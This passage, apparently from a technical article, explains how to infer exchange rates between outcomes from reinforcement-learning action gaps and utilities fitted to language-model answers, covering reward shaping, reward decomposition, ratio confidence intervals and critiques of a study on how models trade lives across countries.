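An action value is an expected discounted sum of rewards. The weights are constants, so we can take them out of the expectation:

Q^π(s,a) = w₁ψ₁^π(s,a) + w₂ψ₂^π(s,a) + …

Here ψᵢ^π(s,a) is the expected discounted count of outcome i when the agent takes action a and then follows π. Subtracting the same expression for another action b gives

Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,b) = Σᵢ wᵢ[ψᵢ^π(s,a) − ψᵢ^π(s,b)]

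An action gap is therefore the weights times the differences in expected discounted counts.

The idea goes back to *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993), which represents a state by how often the agent can expect to visit each state afterwards. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended this from visits to any features of a move, and called the expected discounted counts successor features. The aim was for agents to reuse what they had learned when only the reward changes. The counts depend on the environment and the policy, so an agent that knows them can work out what its old policy is worth under new weights without further experience.

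At the hub the counts are:

| Action at H | Coins | Gems | Value with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, then always take the gem | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Walk, then take the gem half the time | 0 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| Take the coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delay and an unreliable continuation policy change the counts but not the weights. In both of the first two rows, dividing the action gap for walking by its count of gems gives 5, the same rate as for a gem within reach.

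### The same source and the same reference

Suppose the observer takes the gap for walking from one training run and the gap for the coin from another, in which the designer divided all rewards by 5. The gaps are 4.5 and 0.2, and their ratio, 22.5, is not the exchange rate of either agent.

Combining gaps from two environments is also risky, as the damaged path to the corridor showed. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns of the same risk with differences in value inferred from behaviour. The weighted-sum assumption can make gaps from the two environments comparable. On the damaged path, which works one time in ten, walking is worth 0.45 more than leaving and brings 0.09 gems on average, and 0.45/0.09 is again 5. This holds only if failure brings no outcome that matters to the agent.

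The reference action matters as much as the source. The narrow gap at the hub is 3.5, and it compares walking with taking the coin. An observer who divided it by the coin's gap over leaving would conclude that the delayed gem is worth 3.5 coins, which is one coin too low because the two gaps use different reference actions.

A reference action with consequences of its own also distorts the ratio. If leaving the hub incurred a toll of 1, the gaps for walking and for the coin would be 5.5 and 2, and the ratio would drop from 4.5 to 2.75. As the toll grows, the ratio approaches 1, making any two outcomes look almost equally valuable. With a toll of 100, the gaps would be 104.5 and 101, and the ratio would be 1.03.

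"Doing nothing" can be a poor reference because it may only postpone a choice. When the agent can wait at the hub, waiting is worth 4.05, because the agent goes on to collect the gem. Measured against waiting, walking has a gap of 0.45 and the coin has a gap of −3.05, which makes the gem look worth −0.15 coins. The gem counts give the correct value. Waiting brings 0.81 gems and walking brings 0.09 more, so the gem is worth 0.45/0.09, or 5. Economists who study forward-looking people have the same problem with their baseline option. Gao notes that setting its payoff to zero is not a free choice in dynamic models, and Aguirregabiria and colleagues list the resulting biases among the problems that all such models share.

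### Actions with several outcomes

Real actions often have more than one effect. Suppose an agent can do nothing or take one of three actions, two of which cause damage. Each choice ends the episode. A coin has a weight of 1, a gem 5 and damage −3:

| Action | Coins | Gems | Damage | Gap over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take two coins, causing damage | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Take a gem, causing damage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
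| Take one coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing the gem action's gap by the coin's gives 2, so an observer might say that the agent values a gem at two coins. That is the right price for a gem together with the damage, but not for a gem. To separate them, we can solve for the weights:

1. The last row gives the coin a weight of 1.
2. The first row says that two coins and damage add up to −1, so damage has a weight of −3.
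3. The middle row says that a gem and damage add up to 2, so a gem has a weight of 5.

A gem is worth five coins. The two gaps in the naive ratio can't establish this, because they are consistent with any weight for the gem, given a suitable weight for damage. If the observer knows that damage is bad but not how bad, the gaps imply only that a gem is worth more than two coins.

In general, the observer needs as many independent gaps as there are outcomes, meaning that no row of counts is a weighted sum of the others. The solution is unique up to the unit of reward, so *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) groups each set of weights with all its positive multiples.

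*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses similar equations to test whether a robot's values match a human's. If the reward has k weights, a tester who can ask the robot for its reward in different states needs at most k answers, and can use linear regression if the answers are noisy. A tester who can see only state and action values can first compute the rewards from them. If the designer used shaping, these will be the shaped rewards, but shaping doesn't affect equations between action gaps.

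Optimal actions alone give inequalities, not equations. For example, if an agent walks from the hub, we learn only that it values a gem at more than 1.11 coins. But inequalities can be enough for Brown and colleagues, who want to know whether a robot will act well by a human's standards. In one of their gridworlds, the reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for a square of water. Any robot that chooses rationally can be verified there with two questions, each asking which of two routes it prefers. Neither answer shows how many ordinary squares the robot would cross to avoid one square of water.

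### Outcomes that are hard to separate

Solving for weights can magnify errors in the gaps. In the example with damage, the gem's weight equals the second gap plus twice the third, minus the first. If the errors in the gaps are independent and each gap has a standard error of 0.1, the gem's weight has a standard error of 0.24.

The magnification is worse when two outcomes nearly always occur together. Suppose the observer has one action that brings a gem and certain damage, with a gap of 2, and another that brings a gem and a 90 percent chance of damage, with a gap of 2.3. Subtracting shows that a 10 percent chance of damage is worth −0.3, which again gives weights of −3 for damage and 5 for the gem. If the critic overestimated the second gap by 0.1, the weights would be −4 and 6, and the exchange rate would change by one coin.

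Errors in the counts matter too. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when an observer can recover a reward from two agents that share it but act in different environments or have different discount factors. They test whether a matrix built from the transition probabilities, and from the features if the reward is a weighted sum of them, has enough independent columns. They warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the result.

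An observer cannot recover some weights, however many action gaps they collect. If the agent gets a reward for sunny days but cannot affect the weather, every action brings the same expected number of sunny days, so the sunny-day reward cancels out of every gap. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that when part of the environment changes independently of everything the agent does, an observer cannot determine an unrestricted reward from any number of agents.

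### Choosing the list of outcomes

The equations assume a list of outcomes that carry reward. Barreto and colleagues say that assuming a weighted sum of features is not restrictive, because one of the features could be the reward itself. Brown and colleagues similarly say that the features can be as complex as one likes and that a neural network can learn them. However, *Successor Feature Representations*, a 2021 paper on the same framework, counts the assumption as a limitation for arbitrary reward functions.

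The assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features is restrictive when we want to read exchange rates. If the only feature is the reward itself, its weight is 1 and there is nothing to trade it against. The features have to be outcomes that the observer can recognise, such as coins and gems, and the reward might not be a weighted sum of those.

A short list makes the weights easier to determine, as Rolland and colleagues show, but it does so by ruling alternatives out. With only coins and gems on the list, weights of 1 and 5 are the only ones that fit the three gaps in the original problem. Now add two more outcomes, entering the corridor and leaving it empty-handed. For any number k, these weights fit all three gaps:

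| Outcome | Weight | k = 0 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gem | 5 − k | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Entering the corridor | 0.9k | 0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Leaving the corridor empty-handed | −k | 0 | −3 | −5 |

Each value of k corresponds to shaping with a potential of k at the corridor and zero at the hub. The gem is worth five coins if k is 0 and nothing if k is 5. So shaping can change the weight of a single outcome even though it leaves the gaps fixed. An observer who believes the shorter list needs some reason other than the gaps.

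The value of a complete plan doesn't depend on k. Walking to the corridor and taking the gem is worth 0.9k + 0.9(5 − k) = 4.5 coins in every column, so an observer who doubts the list can still give an exchange rate between plans.

### When the next coin is worth less

Constant weights imply that a tenth coin is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that each coin is worth half as much as the one before, while a gem is always worth 5. The state then has to record how many coins the agent holds, since the reward for the next one depends on it. If the agent can take one coin, a gem or nothing, and the choice ends the episode, the gaps over taking nothing are:

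| Coins already held | Gap for one more coin | Gap for the gem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 20 |

Each ratio is a local exchange rate, which holds for one more coin in that state. This agent has no global exchange rate, which would be a single number for all states and quantities. Although the ratio in the first row is 5, the agent would not accept five coins in place of a gem, because five coins are worth 1.94 to it and no number of coins is worth as much as 2.

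An observer can test whether the weights are constant by comparing bundles of different sizes. Here, two coins have a gap of 1.5 over nothing, whereas constant weights would give 2. The observer can also compare the same choice in several states. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values water more when it is thirsty and food more when it is hungry, and model this as a change in the weights. An exchange rate between food and water measured on a thirsty animal would be accurate at the time but soon out of date.

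The value of one outcome can also depend on another. Suppose a gem is worth 2 alone and 5 in a display case, and an empty case is worth nothing. For an agent with neither, the gap for a gem is 2 and the gap for a case is 0, so the ratio of the first to the second is undefined. For an agent that already has a gem, the gap for a case is 3. An agent with both would lose 5 by giving up only the gem and 3 by giving up only the case. If the observer adds these losses, the total is 8, although the gem and case together are worth only 5.

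Treating "a gem in a case" as a further outcome with a weight of 3 makes the reward a weighted sum again, with weights of 2 for the gem and 0 for the case. But each added weight requires another independent gap. Ten outcomes need 55 weights if they interact only in pairs, and 1,023 if they can interact in any combination.

### Rates in chances and rates in quantities

A gap ratio has an exact meaning even when the values of outcomes aren't additive, as long as the agent maximises an expected value. For example, the agent with no coins is indifferent between a certain coin and a one-in-five chance of a gem. Skalse and colleagues analyse this kind of preference between lotteries. It involves only two gaps, so the value of a second coin doesn't matter. The ratio is an exchange rate between the probability of a coin and the probability of a gem, and with constant weights it is also an exchange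 rate between numbers of coins and gems.

The two rates can differ a lot. Suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its return. At the hub, its critic would value walking at √4.5 = 2.12, the coin at 1 and leaving at 0. The gap ratio is 2.12, and the agent is indifferent between the coin and a 47 percent chance of the delayed gem. But it is also indifferent between the delayed gem and a pile of coins worth 4.5, so reading 2.12 as a number of coins would understate the gem's worth by more than half.

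An agent can also dislike risk in a way that no expected value captures. Suppose a critic estimates the average return minus half its standard deviation, and the path works half the time. Walking then has an average return of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 2.25, so the critic's estimate is 1.125. Walking brings 0.45 gems on average, and dividing gives 2.5 coins for a gem within reach instead of 5. If the path always works, the standard deviation is zero and the same calculation gives 5. An observer who suspects an attitude to risk should therefore measure each gap on actions with certain outcomes, or check that the inferred weights stay the same when the probabilities change.

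### Willingness to pay

Economists have used such ratios for decades. In a discrete choice model, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random taste term. A person's willingness to pay for an attribute is the attribute's coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. The attributes correspond to outcome counts, the coefficients to weights, and money to coins.

*The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, uses an example of train journeys that differ in price, duration, number of changes and comfort. Dividing the other coefficients by the price coefficient gives about 26 euros for an hour of travel time, 5 euros for a change of train and 14 euros for a more comfortable class. Estimating all the coefficients jointly serves the same purpose as solving the equations for coins, gems and damage. Small and Verhoef (2007),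 in *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, identify willingness to pay for faster and for more reliable travel as being of special interest to policy.

Gao examines a broader measure, the change in consumer surplus, which puts a price on a change in the whole set of options. In the standard logit model it is

ΔCS = (μ/α)[ln Σ exp(δ′ⱼ/μ) − ln Σ exp(δⱼ/μ)],

where δⱼ and δ′ⱼ are the average values of option j before and after the change, μ is the scale of the random tastes and α is the coefficient of cost. Adding a constant to every value raises both logarithms equally and cancels. Multiplying all values, μ and α by the same number also leaves the result unchanged. Each expression with a logarithm, multiplied by μ, has the same form as the soft value of the corridor, with μ in place of 1/β. For a chooser with μ = 1, adding the gem to a corridor that offered only the exit raises this value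 from 0 to 5.007, which is worth 5.007 coins.

A gap divided by the coin's weight is a simpler case of the same construction. But the level of consumer surplus, like state values, depends on an arbitrary constant.

Gao adds that the cancellation is no longer guaranteed when tastes vary between people. Something similar happens when an observer pools agents. Suppose one agent has gaps of 5 for a gem and 1 for a coin, and another has gaps of 5 and 0.2. Dividing the average gem gap by the average coin gap gives 8.3. If the second agent's designer had used a unit of reward a fifth as large, its gaps would be 25 and 1, and the same calculation would give 15, even though the agents' individual ratios would still be 5 and 25.

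Even separate ratios can be hard to summarise. Train and Weeks, in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to Pay Space*, modelled varied tastes in two ways, by assuming convenient distributions for the coefficients and by modelling willingness to pay directly. The first fitted their data better but implied less reasonable distributions of willingness to pay.

The analogy with agents is imperfect because a survey designer sets the price and duration of each journey, whereas an agent's outcome counts depend on what it will do later. Economists can also usually assume that people prefer to pay less, which fixes the sign of the denominator, but an observer may not be able to make a similar assumption about an agent and its coins.

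### A small or uncertain denominator

Suppose the observer estimates the gaps as 4.5 for walking and 1 for the coin, and each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.5. The true ratio is then between 4/1.5 ≈ 2.7 and 5/0.5 = 10. This range extends much further above the estimated ratio of 4.5 than below it.

If 0.5 is a standard error instead of a limit, the uncertainty is far larger. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains the classic method for this case, which Fieller introduced in 1940. Instead of attaching an error to the ratio, one asks which ratios the data can rule out. If walking were worth exactly ρ coins, the difference

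4.5 − ρ × 1

would be zero apart from error. With independent errors of 0.5, its standard error is 0.5√(1 + ρ²). For ρ = 2, the difference is 2.5, which is 2.24 standard errors from zero, so at the 95 percent level we can reject a rate of 2. For ρ = 100, the difference is −95.5, but its standard error is 50, so we can't reject a rate of 100. The ratios that survive run from 2.2 to 225.

With standard errors of 0.1, the interval would be 3.7 to 5.6. With standard errors of 0.6, the coin's gap would no longer differ significantly from zero. The ratios not ruled out would then be everything above 1.9 and everything below −25, because the coin's true gap might be slightly negative. Gaps that share a reference action have correlated errors, which the method can take into account. If the three action values at the hub have equal and independent errors, and each gap still has a standard error of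 0.5, the interval is 2.4 to 200.

Any method that can never produce an infinite interval can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. Fieller's method can produce them, and according to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), their strangeness may be the main reason practitioners avoid it. The common shortcut, which treats the ratio as approximately a straight-line function of the two gaps, gives an interval from about 0 to 9 in the example. That interval includes ratios near zero that the data rule out, and it leaves out larger ratios, such as 50, that are consistent with the data.

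Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, found the same problem in economic practice. They simulated the ratio of two coefficients, each with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0.51. The standard deviation of the simulated ratios was 0.82 after 100 draws and about 12,770 after 100 million, because a few draws always put the denominator very close to zero. The ratio has no true standard deviation, but the median of the draws settled at 0.97. They cite an old rule that the shortcut is adequate only if the denominator is more than 8.75 times its standard error. By that rule, the coin's gap of 1 would need a standard error below about 0.11.

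Their remedy is to estimate the logarithm of the cost coefficient, which forces the coefficient to be positive. This narrowed the interval substantially in a small sample from one of their data sets but made little difference in the full data. The method can still give very large ratios when the coefficient is near zero. Using it for an agent would be justified only if the observer already knew that the agent values coins.

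Repeating the measurement helps if the observer averages the gaps before taking their ratio. Suppose three training runs with the same rewards all give a gap of 4.5 for walking, but give 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the coin. The ratios are 9, 4.5 and 3, which average 5.5, while the ratio of the average gaps is 4.5. Franz shows that averages of ratios may never converge, however many measurements go into them. He also warns against reporting a ratio only when its confidence interval is finite, because the reported intervals can then contain the true ratio much less often than their stated confidence level implies.

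An observer can also make the denominator larger. If the agent can take ten coins at once, and the error in that gap is still 0.5, dividing the gap by ten gives the weight of one coin to within 0.05. The interval for walking, which was 2.2 to 225, then shrinks to between 3.5 and 5.6. This works only if every coin has the same weight. For the agent that values each coin half as much as the last, ten coins are worth just under 2, and the same calculation would make the delayed gem worth about 22.5 coins.

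## Exchange rates measured in trained systems

Researchers have measured trade-offs in trained systems in two main ways. Some train a critic that predicts each kind of reward separately, which lets them compare two actions on each kind. Others ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fit utilities to the answers.

### A separate critic for each kind of reward

In reward decomposition, the designer records the reward as several numbers that add up to the total, and the agent learns an action value for each. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use these values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. For each type of reward c, they take the difference

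Δ_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

and call the list of differences a reward difference explanation. In the coin-and-gem problem, with one component for coins and one for gems, the explanation for walking instead of taking the coin is +4.5 for gems and −1 for coins. These add up to the action gap of 3.5.

Adding a state potential to any one component leaves all the differences unchanged, since the proof of invariance covers any reward and any policy. But moving reward from one component to another can change the differences without changing the total:

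| How the designer splits the reward | First component, walk − coin | Second component, walk − coin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins; gems | −1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Coins, with potentials of 2 and 10 added; gems | −1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 point for any object; 4 extra points for a gem | −0.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, so how the designer split the reward can't be inferred from its behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the designer of the explanation chooses the split before the agent starts learning.

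The designer also set the exchange rate between gems and coins by giving a gem a reward of 5 and a coin a reward of 1. A gem is therefore worth five coins to this agent, which can be read from the reward function without a critic. The decomposed critic adds a forecast, in this case that walking will yield an expected 0.9 discounted gems.

That forecast depends on a continuation policy, which in turn depends on the learning algorithm. One earlier method, HRA, trains each component as if the agent pursued only that kind of reward. Suppose the agent can also wait at the hub. Waiting is worth 0.9 in the coin component, because the agent could take the coin next, and 4.05 in the gem component, because the agent could still walk. The sum is 4.95, more than the 4.5 for walking, so the agent waits forever, even though it can't collect both the coin and the gem. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this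 failure in a small gridworld. An HRA agent one step away from a treasure that would have ended the episode kept walking into a wall, because its values were computed as if it could still collect some gold as well as the treasure.

Another method, decomposed SARSA, learns the values of the policy the agent follows while exploring. If the agent acts at random 10 percent of the time, it takes the gem on 95 percent of its visits to the corridor, so the gem component for walking is 4.275 instead of 4.5. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer a third method, which picks the next action by its total value and uses that action to update every component. They prove that tables learned this way converge to the component values of the optimal policy.

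When there are many types of reward, the explanation lists only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all of an action's disadvantages. In the earlier choice between a gem that comes with damage and a single coin, the differences are +5 for gems, −3 for damage and −1 for coins. The list needs only the gem, because its advantage of 5 outweighs the combined disadvantages of 4. Shaping and rescaling don't affect this list, but how the designer splits the reward into components does. If the designer had recorded the gem's reward as two components of 2.5 each, the list would need both.

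Decomposition is good at exposing faults. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft gets 100 for landing safely and −100 for crashing, plus penalties for using fuel and shaping rewards for behavior such as slowing down and getting closer to the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the trained agents' choices, even near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

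Exact potential-based shaping could not have had this effect, because it does not change the difference in value between any two actions in a state. Either the shaping rewards in Lunar Lander were not potential-based at the agent's discount factor, or the critic's estimates were wrong. Any designer can run the same check by recording the shaping reward as a separate component and seeing whether the differences in its estimated value between actions are close to zero.

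### What people learn from the components

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help people without AI training. The 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, choosing one of four targets to attack at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. A second also saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent predicted for each action, a third saw maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the predictions, and a fourth saw both. Participants guessed each attack before seeing its explanation, and at the end they described how the agent made decisions.

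The group that saw both maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw only the game (F(1,59) = 8.37, p = 0.005). Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, also did better than those who didn't (F(1,122) = 6.45, p = 0.012). The corresponding result for maps was weaker (p = 0.086). But no group got better during the session at predicting the agent's attacks. At three decision points, the group that saw both explanations predicted worst and the group that saw only the game predicted best. At another, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong.

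The bars were misleading in one respect. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit if it had another option, yet it often predicted heavy penalties for damage to friendly units even when it attacked an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to decomposed SARSA. The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring, and its learned values still included the penalties expected from such attacks. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", all of whom had seen the bars. Anyone who used the bars to calculate an exchange rate between enemy and friendly damage would have combined the values of an exploring agent with the choices of one that no longer explored. Subtracting one action's bars from another's would remove any penalty common to both, but not one that depended on where each action led.

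The study measured how well people understood the agent, but did not test whether they could state its exchange rates. A later experiment came closer to testing this by training agents with different priorities in a driving simulation and in Pacman, then asking participants to identify those priorities. Reward decomposition helped participants do this. However, identifying priorities is easier than estimating an exchange rate, and in both experiments the researchers had written the priorities into the reward function.

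Other researchers have used difference explanations in more practical settings. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies them to agents that adjust video encoding for virtual and augmented reality. A second survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the use of difference explanations in human-robot collaboration and lists several systems that combine them with other kinds of explanation.

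### A worked example from Atari

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the numbers behind a single decision. In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher. In their version, hitting the gopher gives 0.8 and filling one of its holes gives 0.15, so a gopher is worth 5.3 holes. At one point the agent moves left instead of moving left and striking:

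| Component | Left | Left and strike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | 0.396 |
| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | 0.349 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the gopher explains the choice. The differences, 0.396 for gophers and 0.047 for holes, are each a reward per item multiplied by a quantity, so their ratio does not show that the agent values a gopher at 8.4 holes. Given the game's rewards, the agent expects to gain about half a gopher and lose about a third of a hole, both discounted. Someone who knew these quantities but not the rewards could infer from the choice only that a gopher is worth more than 0.63 holes.

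Even the reward values are uncertain here, because Lu and colleagues did not give this agent the separate rewards. Its network learned to split the total itself, under criteria that favour components that depend on small, distinct parts of the screen. In a state where the agent earned both rewards at once, the network estimated 0.827 for the gopher and 0.199 for the hole, while the actual rewards were 0.8 and 0.15. Each estimate is within 0.05 of the actual reward, but together they make a gopher worth 4.2 holes instead of 5.3.

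In MsPacman, their other game, one outcome can give access to another. Eating an energy pill gives a reward of 1 and also lets Pacman eat up to four ghosts, each worth 5. Lu and colleagues report that this dependence made the components hard to separate. If the designer records the rewards separately, they still add up, but the total gap for eating a pill then includes the ghosts that the agent expects to catch afterwards, so it doesn't measure the value of the pill alone.

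### Forced choices between lives

The designers of these game-playing agents wrote the reward functions, but nobody wrote down how a language model should trade one country's lives against another's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such rates from the models' answers. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Their calculation has four steps:

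1. Show the model two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from terminal illness, and ask which state of the world it prefers. The model must answer "A" or "B". Repeat the question, usually ten times, and swap the order of the outcomes.
2. Fit a utility to each outcome. The model of choice is Thurstonian, meaning that each utility varies at random around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))], where Φ is here the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential.
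3. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, fit a curve U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X to the average utilities of different quantities N.
4. Find the quantity M of another good Y that has the same utility as N units of X.

A state potential cannot distort the answers, because each question is a single choice with no later rewards, and anything that adds the same amount to both options cancels. The choice also involves no discount factor or continuation policy. To compare two states, an observer needs an earlier state with one action leading to each, and the question serves as that earlier state.

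The second step uses only differences between utilities, so their zero point and unit are arbitrary. As with the softmax, the sizes of the differences depend on an assumed form for the noise. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries and found that, in larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This gives some independent support for the sizes of the differences, because the two utilities would generally not agree if the fitted scale had badly distorted those sizes.

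The last step sets two utility levels equal, but both are on the same scale, so the zero point and the unit still cancel:

ln M = (a_X ln N + b_X − b_Y)/a_Y

If both curves have the same slope a, this simplifies to

M/N = exp[(b_X − b_Y)/a]

The exchange rate is therefore the exponential of a ratio of differences. The numerator is the difference in utility between one unit of each good, and the denominator is the slope, which measures how strongly utility responds to quantity. Suppose one gem has a utility 1.61 higher than one coin. A gem is worth five coins if the slope is 1 and 25 coins if the slope is 0.5, although the model's preference for one gem over one coin is the same. A high rate between two countries' lives can thus reflect a strong preference for one country or a weak response to the number of people.

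The logarithmic curve assumes that each further unit is worth less than the one before, instead of the same amount. If two goods have different slopes, no single exchange rate between them applies to all quantities. For example, if gems have a slope of 1, coins have a slope of 0.5, and one gem is worth 25 coins, then two gems are worth 100 coins. The curve also has no value for zero units, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it can't show how much better it is to save one life than none. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves usually fit very well, and they leave out goods for which the mean squared error exceeds 0.05. A good fit supports using the curve within the range of quantities they tested.

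Their study of delayed rewards depends more directly on the zero of utility. They find how much money after a delay a model treats as equal to $1,000 now, and use the ratio of the two amounts as a discount factor. If the model treats $2,000 in a year as equal to $1,000 now, the discount factor is 0.5. But this is the discount factor for utility only if utility is proportional to money. If utility were the logarithm of the number of dollars, the discount factor would be 6.91/7.60, or 0.91, and adding a constant to the logarithm would change it again. A hyperbolic curve, in which discounting slows as the delay grows, fits GPT-4o's answers much better than an exponential one. The curve describes how the model trades amounts of money over time, which need not be how it discounts utility.

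### Asking the question differently

Mazeika and colleagues checked their utilities against changes in language, punctuation, phrasing and answer labels, and found high correlations. But a correlation across many outcomes depends mostly on the large differences between them, so it can stay high even if the small difference between two countries changes. Taking an exponential magnifies that change.

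An independent replication used the released code but changed what each option said. In the original question, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved and the other that 500 Muslims are saved. The reframed version also stated that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's rates then moved much closer to 1:

| Exchange rate | Original question | Reframed question |
|---|---|---|
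| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the sizes of the preferences changed. With the reframed wording, the rate between US and Japanese lives fell by about 70 percent on a logarithmic scale. Even with the original wording, the replication found a rate of 6.2 instead of roughly 10. The evidence for GPT-4o's ranking of these groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate, and some of the reframed rates may differ from 1 only because of noise.

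The reframed question supplies a reference outcome, so if utilities add up, it compares how much each group benefits from being saved instead of dying. The original question compares two pieces of good news without specifying what happens to everyone else. News can also carry other information, since learning that people were saved from an illness implies that they were ill. The options then differ in more than whose lives are saved, which breaks the premise that each action differs from the reference in only one outcome.

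The original work's first author replied that the questions deliberately compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and that spelling out the deaths describes different states. The author added that the options in the terminal-illness questions already imply that only one group will be saved. The author also conceded that the models have no single utility function, and said that forthcoming results would show rates much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. If so, an exchange rate depends on how the model answers, and a rate from quick answers may not predict what the same model would decide after reasoning.

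A later test applied a similar method to models released in 2025. Most of them still valued lives unequally by race and sex, although Grok 4 Fast came close to treating the groups equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable of the immigration-related groups tested and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. A rate calculated from either label therefore partly measures how the model responds to the wording.

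Critics have also questioned whether these answers predict decisions. A model that picks "A" in a questionnaire may not give the same weights to nationalities when it advises on a military conflict or compares charities. Mazeika and colleagues did ask some questions that the model answered in its own words, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, but these questions were hypothetical too. A more direct test would give a model a realistic task in which its choices affect people from different countries, then vary their nationalities and numbers until its decision changes.

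## Gaps read from trained networks

An observer can read action gaps from an agent's critic without having to word any questions, but the critic's estimates may be wrong. The proofs of invariance covered exact values and tables of estimates, whereas most trained critics are neural networks with limited capacity. Shaping can change the gaps between such a critic's estimates even though it leaves the true action gaps fixed.

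### Small differences between large numbers

Suppose a designer gives the hub a potential of −1,000, so that walking, the coin and leaving are worth 1,004.5, 1,001 and 1,000. A critic that gave all three the value 1,001.83 would be within 0.3 percent of each but would contain no information about the gaps. Training usually minimises the squared error in the values, so a network can achieve a low error by learning how values differ between states while learning little about how they differ between actions. An error shared by all actions in a state cancels from the gaps, as a potential does. But if the errors for the coin and leaving differ by just 1, the gap of 1 between them can vanish or double. Wiltzer and colleagues point out that gaps are especially vulnerable when they are small because the agent acts many times a second.

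The critic also needs enough information to learn the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained their grid agents with PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy together with a critic of state values. Such an agent estimates advantages from the critic's one-step errors,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the critic has learned exactly V − Φ, the bonus cancels and δ is the same with and without shaping. This holds only if terminal states have zero potential and the software treats time limits correctly and does not normalise rewards. The experiments did normalise rewards, and the critic's input covered only a small window around the agent, while the potential depended on the agent's position on the whole map.

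A variant of the coin-and-gem problem shows how a limited view can distort a gap. Suppose the hub leads to two corridors, left and right, that look identical to the critic. Each contains a gem worth 5, but the designer has given them potentials of 10 and 6, so their shaped values are −5 and −1. A critic that sees both equally often and can't tell them apart learns −3 for each. With a potential of 2 at the hub, whose shaped value is 2.5, the one-step estimates are:

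| Action | Shaped reward | Discounted value of the corridor, by the critic | Estimated advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk left | 7 | −2.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Walk right | 3.4 | −2.7 | −1.8 | 0 |

The critic now implies a gap of 3.6 between two equally good actions. Without shaping, it would make no error, because both corridors are worth 5. Estimates based on complete runs would be right even with shaping, because the bonuses telescope.

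Khabibullaev and Dandekar found no detectable effect of window size on the benefit of shaping. But in a task with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the smaller window and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. One possible cause was a side effect of negative potentials, which give a small bonus for every step spent standing still. An agent that spends a full episode of 324 steps at the starting distance collects 3.24 in bonuses before discounting, while reaching the goal gives less than 1. Shifting the potential so that standing still was penalized did not eliminate the loops, so the bonus alone does not explain them.

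### A potential changes the approximation error

Tang and colleagues present a method that computes advantages for any reward from features learned in advance, and they work out how shaping affects its error. They split an advantage into two parts. The first compares the action's immediate reward with the policy's average, and the method calculates it exactly. The second covers all later reward, and the method approximates it with a limited number of features. Shaping with a potential moves value between the two parts. Their sum, the true advantage, stays the same, but the part the method has to approximate can grow or shrink.

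The effect is easiest to see with no features at all, so that the method ignores later reward completely. At the hub, its gaps are then just differences in immediate reward:

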